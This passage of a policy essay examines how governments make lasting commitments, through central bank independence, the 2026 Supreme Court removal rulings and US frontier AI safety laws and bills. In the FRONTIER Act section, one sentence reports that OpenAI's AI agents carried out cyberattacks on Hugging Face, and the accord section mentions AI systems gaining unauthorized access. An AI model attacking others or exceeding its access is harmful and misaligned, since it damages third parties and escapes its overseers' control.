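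Some of the pressure comes from the government's own budget decisions. An amendment to the 2026 budget, published by Rijksfinanciën, the Dutch public finance website, explains that the fund had overspent in 2025, that ministers had earlier moved money into later years, and that they had withheld the usual adjustment for rising prices. To cover the gap, they brought about €225 million forward from 2027. Withholding the price adjustment reduces the work the fund can pay for without loosening the legal standard. If construction costs rise by 3% and the budget stays the same, the fund can pay for about 3% less work, and the loss is permanent unless someone makes it up later.

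### Why the Dutch case is unusual

In November 2008, three months after China opened its first high-speed rail line, California voters approved almost $10 billion in bonds for a line between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Planners expected it to cost about $33 billion and open by 2020. By 2024 the official estimate had risen to $89–128 billion. Builders have concentrated on a section through the Central Valley, and no passengers have travelled on it yet.

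Land purchases, lawsuits and environmental reviews slowed the work, but the funding commitment was also weak from the start. The bonds covered less than a third of the original cost estimate, and nobody had promised the rest. Federal support changed with the party in the White House. Donald Trump's administration withdrew $929 million in 2019, Joe Biden's restored it, and Trump's second administration cancelled about $4 billion in 2025. California's legislature responded that year by committing $1 billion a year until 2045, which gave the project a long-term source of state money 17 years after the vote.

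The Dutch have not always done well with railways either. Their high-speed line to Belgium opened about two years late, in 2009. The trains built for it began running to Brussels in December 2012, and the operators withdrew them within six weeks because of faults. The Delta Programme has operated under much the same political institutions, so Dutch institutions alone cannot explain why flood protection has done better.

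Part of the explanation is probably that a stronger dike protects the people behind it as soon as it is finished, whereas half a railway between two cities is of little use to either. If a Dutch government cuts the budget for a year, fewer dikes are strengthened, but the finished ones still protect people. The danger of flooding is also unusually easy to understand in a country where about a quarter of the land lies below sea level. And the water boards, some of which date from the Middle Ages, collect taxes for water management every year, whichever parties govern in The Hague.

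## Central banks and other independent agencies

The Dutch delta commissioner and Britain's Climate Change Committee can only advise ministers, but central bankers can raise interest rates in an election year, and the government that appointed them has to accept it. Giving central bankers this power is a form of delegation, which means handing a decision to a body that elected leaders do not direct day to day. Most rich democracies now control inflation this way, and economists have studied the results for decades. Central banks therefore offer the best evidence on whether a government can keep a promise by delegating it.

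### Why governments give power away

In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), Robert Barro and David Gordon turned Kydland and Prescott's argument into a small model. The government dislikes inflation but benefits from inflation that people did not expect. Employers and workers agree wages in advance, so when prices rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more. The government tries to minimise this loss:

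Loss = ½π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, and *b* is the value the government puts on each point of surprise. Raising inflation slightly adds to the government's loss at a rate of π and reduces it at a rate of *b*, so the government raises inflation until π equals *b*. If *b* is 4, it chooses 4% inflation. But everyone can work this out, so they expect 4% and write it into their wage agreements. The inflation then surprises nobody and creates no jobs, and the loss is ½ × 4² = 8. If the government promised zero inflation and kept its promise, the loss would be 0. But once people believe the promise, the government can reduce its loss further, to 8 − 16 = −8, by breaking it and choosing 4%.

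Barro and Gordon thought a government's concern for its reputation could solve part of the problem. Suppose people who have been fooled expect 4% inflation for one year before trusting the government again, and the government multiplies next year's losses by 0.6. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains it 8 now and loses it 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 later, so it breaks the promise. A promise of 1% is just believable, because breaking it gains 4.5 now and loses 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5 later. So a government that relies on its reputation has to promise higher inflation than it would like. A government that expects to lose the next election has little reason to keep even that promise.

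In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed a different remedy, appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker who gives inflation twice as much weight as the public does chooses 2% inflation instead of 4%, and the public's loss falls from 8 to 2.

Appointing a central banker who is stricter on inflation than the public has a drawback when the economy suffers a shock, such as a jump in oil prices. Suppose a shock would cut output by 4%, each point of surprise inflation restores one point of output, and the public wants to minimize the sum of the squares of inflation and lost output. A policymaker who shared the public's preferences would allow 2 points of inflation and let output fall by 2%. A banker who gave inflation three times as much weight would allow only 1 point and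 let output fall by 3%. Rogoff concluded that the best banker gives inflation more weight than the public does, but still gives some weight to output.

Bennett McCallum raised a more basic objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995), arguing that delegation only moves the problem. A government tempted to break its promise will also be tempted to dismiss the banker who is keeping it. Delegation works only if dismissing the banker is harder than breaking the promise would have been. The usual legal device is removal protection, which allows officials to be dismissed only for stated causes such as misconduct.

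### Does independence lower inflation?

The best-known evidence that it does is *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993). They compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and found that those with more independent central banks had much lower inflation. It averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. They found no clear relationship between independence and the level or variability of growth or unemployment, so they did not find the drawback Rogoff described either.

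A correlation across 16 countries cannot show that central bank independence caused low inflation. Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that countries with a strong financial industry opposed to inflation get both low inflation and an independent central bank. Germans also remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and might have voted against a government that let inflation rise, regardless of the legal status of the Bundesbank, their central bank.

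Legal independence can also differ from the real thing. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries in 1992. Stronger laws went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. There, how often governors lost their jobs was a better guide. Argentina replaced its governor almost once a year on average from 1950 to 1989, whatever the statute said about the length of the term. (High inflation can of course also cost a governor the job.)

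Later studies cover more countries and follow each one over time. In *Price Stability and Central Bank Independence* (2015), Cristina Bodea and Raymond Hicks studied 78 countries from 1973 to 2008 and found that legal independence restrained growth in the money supply in democracies, where an opposition and a free press can expose interference. In *More Effective than We Thought* (2020), Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in developing countries too, especially the more democratic ones. The research suggests that independence helps, though by less than the 1993 comparison implied, and mostly where someone can make the government obey its own law.

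Evidence on political pressure supports the same conclusion. Thomas Drechsel used presidential archives to count meetings and calls between American presidents and officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Richard Nixon, who wanted low interest rates before the 1972 election, had 160 such contacts, while Bill Clinton had six. Drechsel estimated that pressure like Nixon's raised prices strongly and for years without a lasting gain in output, which is close to what Barro and Gordon's model predicts.

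Turkey is a more extreme case. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. The lira fell by as much as 15% on the first trading day after the third dismissal, and inflation passed 85% in October 2022. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan let a new team raise the main interest rate from 8.5% to 50%.

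### Two rulings on the same day

The United States had used removal protection since 1887. Congress gave it to the heads of dozens of agencies that regulate business, not just central bankers, on the theory that experts with fixed terms would make steadier decisions than presidential appointees. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, after Franklin Roosevelt fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

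In March 2025 Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. He alleged no misconduct and told them only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. The FTC uses that power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own hearings, and sues in federal court.

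The same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, keep her job for now. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025 over an allegation that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the board. She denies it, and prosecutors have not charged her. Roberts wrote that the law entitled her to see the evidence and answer it before the president decided. He also upheld the rule that a president can dismiss a governor only for cause, and set "a substantial threshold" for what counts as cause. Otherwise, he argued, governors would know that any past misstep could become a pretext for firing them, and would think about that when they voted.

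Roberts explained the different treatment mainly by history. The first Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 whose directors answered to private shareholders, and a second bank followed in 1816, with the president appointing only five of its 25 directors. The Federal Reserve has a similar purpose and is partly private, since commercial banks own its 12 regional banks. Justices on both sides found the distinction hard to defend. Elena Kagan had written in an earlier case that the Federal Reserve's independence has the same constitutional basis as that of other agencies, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025). Amy Coney Barrett, who voted against Slaughter, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). But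 of the four dissenters in Cook's case, only Clarence Thomas argued that her protection might be unconstitutional. The others objected mainly that the Court had decided too much too early.

The Court did not decide whether the president can ultimately dismiss Cook, and it left him free to try again, which he has done. In October Trump set up a committee to investigate her, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Her lawyers called the committee biased, and EconoTimes' *Cook's Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026) reported that she would not attend its hearing, now set for 14 December, unless the committee's membership and procedure changed. Removal protection has so far kept her in office for 15 months, but she has had to fight for her job in court during that time.

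### What Congress can still build for AI

A federal AI regulator that could write safety rules, fine labs or take them to court would use the same powers as the FTC. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, concludes that the Slaughter decision rules out one of the most popular proposals for governing AI, a commission whose members the president cannot fire at will. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed an independent body to license AI models, and industry leaders told Congress in 2023 that they liked the idea.

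If Congress passed such a law anyway, the courts would probably strike out the removal protection and leave the rest, as they have done before. The president would then control a powerful regulator that Congress had designed to be independent. Congress could write that the agency's powers lapse if the courts strike out the protection, but then a lab could escape regulation by challenging the protection in court.

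Giving the Federal Reserve responsibility for AI safety would not work either. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in a footnote that the ruling on Fed governor Lisa Cook does not mean Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers remote from monetary policy.

The most obvious remaining option is a body that investigates and reports but gives no orders. The Court noted that such work may merely help Congress to legislate, in which case it is not executive power. That exception looks narrow to the National Law Review, which notes that the dissent listed the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies at risk. The board investigates industrial accidents and cannot fine anyone. A safer home might be Congress's own branch of government, where the head of the Government Accountability Office serves a 15-year term and the president cannot dismiss him. An AI office on that model could test systems and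 publish the results, though it could not stop a release. (The existing US centre that tests AI models is part of the Commerce Department and answers to its secretary.)

Congress can also write the safety requirement into the statute, so that no regulator has the discretion to drop it. For example, a law could forbid the release of any model above a certain size without a published test report. A president could not repeal that law alone but could leave it unenforced, because the Court repeated in *Slaughter* that the executive decides how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers. Congress might let private citizens sue instead, as it does over air pollution, but federal courts hear only people who can show a concrete injury, which is difficult when the harm is a disaster that has not happened. Precise statutory rules also go out of date quickly in a field that changes every few months. Congress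 could solve that problem by leaving the details to an agency, but the president would then control them.

Voting rules are another possibility. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. This would make it harder for a new president to loosen safety rules, but a president could easily paralyse the agency by firing members and leaving their seats empty. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had dismissed a member, leaving too few to vote.

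Judges are harder to remove. Ordinary federal judges serve for life, but the Court left open whether judges of specialist courts, such as the Tax Court, keep their protection from removal. Congress could require a lab to get a court's approval before releasing a dangerous model, much as investigators need a warrant before a search. But a court can rule only on the evidence put before it, so someone would still have to test the model and argue against the lab.

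State governments have the most freedom, because the constitutional clause behind *Slaughter* applies only to the federal executive. California's governor appoints the commissioners who regulate its electricity companies, but only a two-thirds vote of both houses of the legislature can remove them. A state AI commission could have the same protection and still have the power to fine a lab or block a release. The main weakness of a state commission is that federal law overrides state law. Days after the ruling, the FTC suggested in a policy statement that the consumer protection law it enforces may already override some state AI laws, even though that law does not say so. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) treats this as an early sign of how commissioners behave when the president can fire them. Since Trump had removed the FTC's Democrats more than a year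 earlier, it may equally show that appointments already gave presidents most of the control they wanted, as a commentator for Tech Policy Press argues.

The president can't dismiss private auditors, but they may depend on the companies they audit. Wilf-Townsend cites a study in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors chosen and paid by factories systematically under-reported pollution. When researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and checked their work, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. An AI law could copy those rules. But auditors only report findings, which a government can ignore if it dislikes them.

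### Commissioners for future generations

Bodies that only advise are the easiest to insulate, so it matters how long they last. Several parliaments have appointed an official to represent future generations, with mixed results.

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and put a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, in charge. Shoham could demand information from ministries and ask for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which in practice let him delay it. Members of the Knesset came to resent the interference and the expense. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, they appointed no successor, and a few years later they repealed the commission's legal basis.

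Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as commissioner for future generations in 2008. He investigated citizens' complaints and could call on authorities and companies to stop harming the environment. After Fidesz won its supermajority, a new constitution merged Hungary's ombudsmen into one office from 2012, and the commissioner's post became that of a deputy, with a smaller staff and few powers of its own.

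The same reform cut short the term of Hungary's data protection commissioner. European Union law requires data protection authorities to be independent, so the European Commission took Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2014 that the country had broken the law. By then a successor had held the post for two years. Still, Hungary had to answer to an outside court for removing the commissioner, which it never had to do for demoting the other official.

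Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can advise and review public bodies but not overrule them. The post has survived a change of commissioner, but Labour led the Welsh government throughout the post's first decade. Like Britain's Climate Change Act, it has lasted a long time without facing a hostile government.

### Who defends a central bank?

Law is only part of what protects central banks. The Bundesbank's independence rested on an ordinary statute that a simple majority could have changed. In 1997 Germany's finance minister, Theo Waigel, tried to revalue the bank's gold so that the budget would meet the conditions for joining the euro. The bank objected in public, newspapers and voters took its side, and the government backed down within days. The European Central Bank has much stronger legal protection, because every EU member state would have to agree to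 a new treaty to change its independence.

Legal independence did not protect the Second Bank of the United States from political opposition. Andrew Jackson, who opposed any national bank he could not control, vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832 and then easily won re-election. Congress did not create another central bank until 1913, after five financial panics.

Investors in financial markets are a supporting constituency for modern central banks, meaning a group that gains from a policy and will defend it. They also react quickly. On 21 April 2025, after Trump had repeatedly attacked the Federal Reserve's chairman, Jerome Powell, American share prices fell by more than 2%, though investors were also worried about tariffs. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. In the example of the skipped safety test at the start, the penalty had to come on the day of the decision,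 as it does in a market crash. Supreme Court justice Brett Kavanaugh, who was in the majority in both cases, also warned that even temporary doubt about the Federal Reserve's status could cause "turmoil in the U.S. and world economies", according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. No justice in the majority expressed a similar fear about the FTC.

Markets are not enough by themselves to protect a central bank's independence. In Turkey, investors made Erdoğan's policy very expensive, but he took more than two years to change it. Investors also did not stop Trump from trying to fire Cook. Markets and law probably work best together, because the law forces a president to act slowly and publicly, which gives investors time to respond.

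An AI safety regulator would have far less of this support. Holders of government bonds can lose money within minutes when a president threatens a central bank, whereas AI labs' share prices might well rise if a president weakened their regulator. Insurers and businesses that depend on safe systems could come to defend the regulator, but their losses would come later and would be harder to trace to the decision to weaken it.

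### The case against insulated experts

Many people would object to such a regulator even if it could be made safe from dismissal, because if neither voters nor elected leaders can remove unelected experts, nobody answers for their mistakes. Roberts made this argument in *Slaughter*, writing that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that an agency shielded from the president is still subject to politics, because it often becomes more obedient to Congress. Independent central banks do make mistakes; the Federal Reserve spent months calling American inflation temporary before it reached 9.1% in June 2022.

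The usual reply is that delegation is itself a democratic choice. An elected legislature creates the agency, sets its goal and can take the power back by passing another law. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that delegation is acceptable when the legislature has set a clear goal that the public can monitor, and when the experts do not make big choices about who gains and who loses. Controlling inflation comes close to meeting those conditions, partly because anyone can compare the official inflation figure with a 2% target.

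Independent agencies are a poor fit for AI safety. There is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, and a year without a disaster may reflect good regulation or good luck. Deciding how much risk to accept in return for new medicines or faster growth is also a political choice. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, Freedman therefore proposes protecting only the measurement of risk from politics and leaving every binding decision to elected governments. Freedman runs an organisation that promotes private AI testing and so has an interest in the answer, but this division meets much of the objection that independent agencies are undemocratic.

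A government could still ignore the measurements. New Zealand's 1989 central bank law offers a possible remedy. It let ministers override the bank's inflation goal for up to a year, but only through a published order put before parliament. Susanne Lohmann showed in 1992 that such an override can improve on Rogoff's strict banker, provided the government loses something by using it. The banker stays strict in ordinary times and gives way in a severe crisis. A US law could similarly let the president approve a model that had failed its safety tests, but only if he published the test results and signed the order himself. The president would keep the final decision, so the law would have a good chance of surviving *Slaughter*, and voters would know he was responsible.

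## United States AI safety policy since 2023

Congress has never passed a law setting safety rules for frontier labs. American policy has consisted of executive orders, a small testing office, a few state laws and company promises. Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025, after the first of these measures appeared, so there is already some evidence about which kinds survive a change of president.

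### An order that lasted 448 days

President Biden issued an executive order on 30 October 2023 that set the first federal safety requirements for the most powerful AI models. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report it to the government, along with its safety test results and the measures protecting it from theft. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, which might help someone design a pathogen. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order based these rules on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents wide powers over industry.

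President Biden's October 2023 executive order required labs developing the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the government, but allowed them to release a model regardless of the results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

Trump had campaigned on a promise to repeal Biden's order, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need a vote, and he gave no formal notice. Repealing a completed regulation would have taken longer, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments first. The order also had two of the weaknesses that Lewis found in short-lived American agencies, since it rested on an executive decision and the presidency had passed to the other party.

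Parts of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI survived where others adopted them. Federal agencies kept the chief AI officers that Biden had told them to appoint. California and New York used the order's training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations in their own laws, and the main bill now before the House of Representatives uses it too.

In early June 2026, Trump also used an executive order to set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The next president can revoke it on 20 January 2029 as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

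### One office, three names

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and write guidance on testing them. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency that sets technical standards. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute examine their major new models before release. The agreements were voluntary, and no statute established the institute.

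The institute outlasted the order but was renamed twice. Its first director left in February 2025, and that June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". In 2026 Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). By November the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

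CAISI's changes of leadership have probably mattered more than its changes of name. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), a Commerce official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the head of NIST was still filling in as director.

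CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has also stopped publishing its research. In August members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had suddenly ceased to appear, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the office more money and support. It is unusual for a company to lobby on behalf of the people who test its products, and it suggests that CAISSI has at least the beginnings of a supporting constituency. (A lab may also prefer a friendly government tester to a stricter regulator.)

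According to the same report, which relies on two unnamed former officials, the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could make CAISI, a tiny office, more prominent and perhaps better funded. The arrangement could also help warnings about dangerous models reach someone who can act on them.

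CAISSI had little formal independence to lose because it already answered to a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss. The halt in publication is more worrying, and it came before the new reporting line was known. Britain's Climate Change Committee gained influence because all parties could read and cite its work. If CAISSI's findings go only to the White House, they may well influence this president, but Congress and the public cannot tell when he ignores them. The optimistic view would look much stronger if CAISSI resumed publishing and Congress raised its budget.

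The House Science Committee voted unanimously on 25 June 2026 to advance a bill that would give the office a statutory basis. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Under a statute, a president could not abolish the office without Congress. The statute would do less about the office's current problems of vacancies, small budgets and unpublished reports, and Lewis's method would count CAISSI as a survivor despite them.

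### California and New York

States began writing their own rules as federal ones disappeared. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 applies mainly to labs that have trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

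The law therefore makes it a legal duty for a lab to follow its own safety framework, but the lab still writes that framework. It can loosen the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These rules make it harder for a lab to break a commitment quietly. The fines are also small. Even a lab that only just meets the revenue threshold takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, so a single fine is unlikely to outweigh the cost of a month's delay, and bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent.

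New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. The version the legislature first passed would have barred labs from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The final law gives labs 72 hours to report an incident, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the June draft appeared in Congress, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

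In both California and New York, requirements that would have stopped or delayed an AI model's release were the hardest to enact, and disclosure requirements were easier. British and Australian climate policy followed a similar pattern.

Voters in California and New York elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so neither the governor nor the president can dismiss the person who enforces these laws. Either state's legislature could still repeal its law by an ordinary vote. Neither state has yet had a government hostile to its law, and SB 53 is only eleven months old. Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, leaves office in January 2027.

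### Washington's attempts to override the states

The federal government has been a more serious opponent of state AI regulation. Congress can override state laws by passing conflicting federal ones, which is called preemption. In 2025 Republicans tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language in November. That attempt also failed.

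On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. The order asked for recommendations for a federal law to replace the state rules, and directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when existing federal law might override them.

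The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, and the FTC issued its policy statement in the summer. But a president cannot cancel a state law without Congress or a court, and the order's threats did not stop Illinois from passing its bill. In July, U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a new federal bill still listed the California, New York and Illinois measures as statutes to override, which would have been unnecessary if the order had already invalidated them.

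President Trump alone could revoke Biden's order, which Congress had never voted on, but SB 53 remains in force despite two attempts in Congress and a presidential order aimed at overriding state AI laws. State laws are harder to remove because a federal opponent needs the agreement of other veto players. That protection could disappear quickly if Congress passed a preemption law, and the main safety bills in Congress all include preemption.

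### The June draft and its three-year limit

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require labs with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish safety frameworks or face fines of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general would help enforce the federal standards. For three years, states could not pass their own laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but they could still regulate how people use them.

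Trahan's office argued that transparency and auditing standards should be set federally. A single set of rules would also be simpler for labs and would cover those that no state regulates. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that states had protected people from technology companies while Congress stalled, and that the draft would turn today's minimum standards into a maximum.

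The time limit addresses part of his objection. If a later government neglected the federal rules, states would regain their powers after three years without needing a vote in Congress. But three years is long compared with the shorter forecasts of when the most dangerous systems will arrive.

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

In July Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. Any company that has trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold would have to publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new such model by the time it deploys the model. Larger companies, those that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million, would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an independent audit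 every year.

The bill's strictest rules apply to labs that have spent at least $10 billion on AI and taken in more than $5 billion over three years. Each would have to hire an outside verifier licensed by the government. Auditors only check whether a lab follows its framework, but the verifier would also judge whether the lab's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its risk of catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Because labs would choose and pay their verifiers, the arrangement has some of the weakness that researchers found among factory auditors in Gujarat, although the licensing rules would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry.

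If a verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension would last up to 45 days. A final one would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day and could go to prison for deliberate violations.

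The commerce secretary would appoint the official who runs the system, the under secretary for AI security. Neither would have removal protection, so the bill should avoid the constitutional problem in *Slaughter*, but its enforcement would depend heavily on the president. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make it easier for a later government to loosen the rules than to tighten them:

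- The under secretary could raise the size thresholds by regulation, which would exempt more labs, but could not lower them. The new thresholds would still have to cover the developers whose work poses a catastrophic risk, so a court might reject a blatant exemption.
- An emergency suspension would end after at most 135 days if the secretary did nothing. Sweden's pension formula has the opposite default.
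- No president could use another legal power to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect labs from arbitrary orders, but it would also leave the country dependent on one official's willingness to act.

State attorneys general who joined the scheme could sue labs under the federal law, which provides some protection against weak federal enforcement. But if the US attorney general then sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. An administration friendly to a lab could therefore delay a strong state case by bringing a weak federal one.

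The bill's ban on state rules is narrower than the June draft's, covering only disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. But unlike the draft's ban, it has no end date. If federal enforcement faded, states could not impose new duties in those areas until Congress changed the law. The ban is therefore more durable than the safety duties meant to replace state rules.

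If the FRONTIER Act became law, repealing it outright would be difficult, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome determined opposition and the president can veto them. The same obstacles make the act hard to pass. In August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called for a committee vote in September and for new rules on keeping models contained, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). OpenAI's AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In mid-September seven Democrats and three Republicans wrote to House leaders asking for urgent action on AI bills, according to U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and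 promised the full text later, as Targeted News Service reported.

### Stronger proposals in the Senate

Senate negotiators have discussed going further. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been working on a bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would require labs to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, though the lab could appeal to a federal court. It would also override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

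By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the tests and how much power the government should have. The extent of that power will largely determine how well the bill lasts. If the law barred the sale of any model that hadn't passed the tests, a government that neglected testing would hold up the industry, and labs would demand that it fund the tests. If models could go on sale unless the government objected, a later administration could end the policy in practice by never objecting.

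The SAFE AI Act is still an outline rather than a bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the most drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Presidents can dismiss cabinet secretaries at will, so a later president who disliked the ban could appoint one who would not enforce it. A total ban is easier for outsiders to monitor than a duty to take adequate precautions, but it would impose by far the largest immediate costs, giving the labs and their investors strong reasons to fight for its repeal.

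### A "morally binding" accord

While Congress debated, Trump signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. The companies agreed to maintain strong internal safety controls, have an independent auditor check them and set up board committees to review the results. According to The Straits Times, the accord also includes measures to prevent AI systems from gaining unauthorized access. Biden had obtained voluntary commitments from several of the same companies in 2023.

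Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). He planned to appoint a board of about ten people and someone to oversee the agreement. ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

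No one can fine a company for leaving the accord. The FTC might be able to sue a lab for deception if it falsely told customers that it was following the accord, but the president now controls the FTC. Rivals have mixed incentives to police one another, since exposing a competitor's poor controls invites scrutiny of their own. The accord lets labs promise the same precautions at the same time, which may reduce their fear of losing customers to a less careful rival. It also says that turning the steps into law "may make sense" eventually. If Congress did so, the accord's main achievement would be getting the companies to agree in advance, much as Sweden's parties agreed on pension cuts before the cuts took effect.

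### A new Congress in January

Republicans have controlled both chambers of Congress since January 2025 but will no longer control both when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Every bill that has not become law by then lapses, including the FRONTIER Act and the bill to give CAISSI a statutory basis. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but the committees have to start over.

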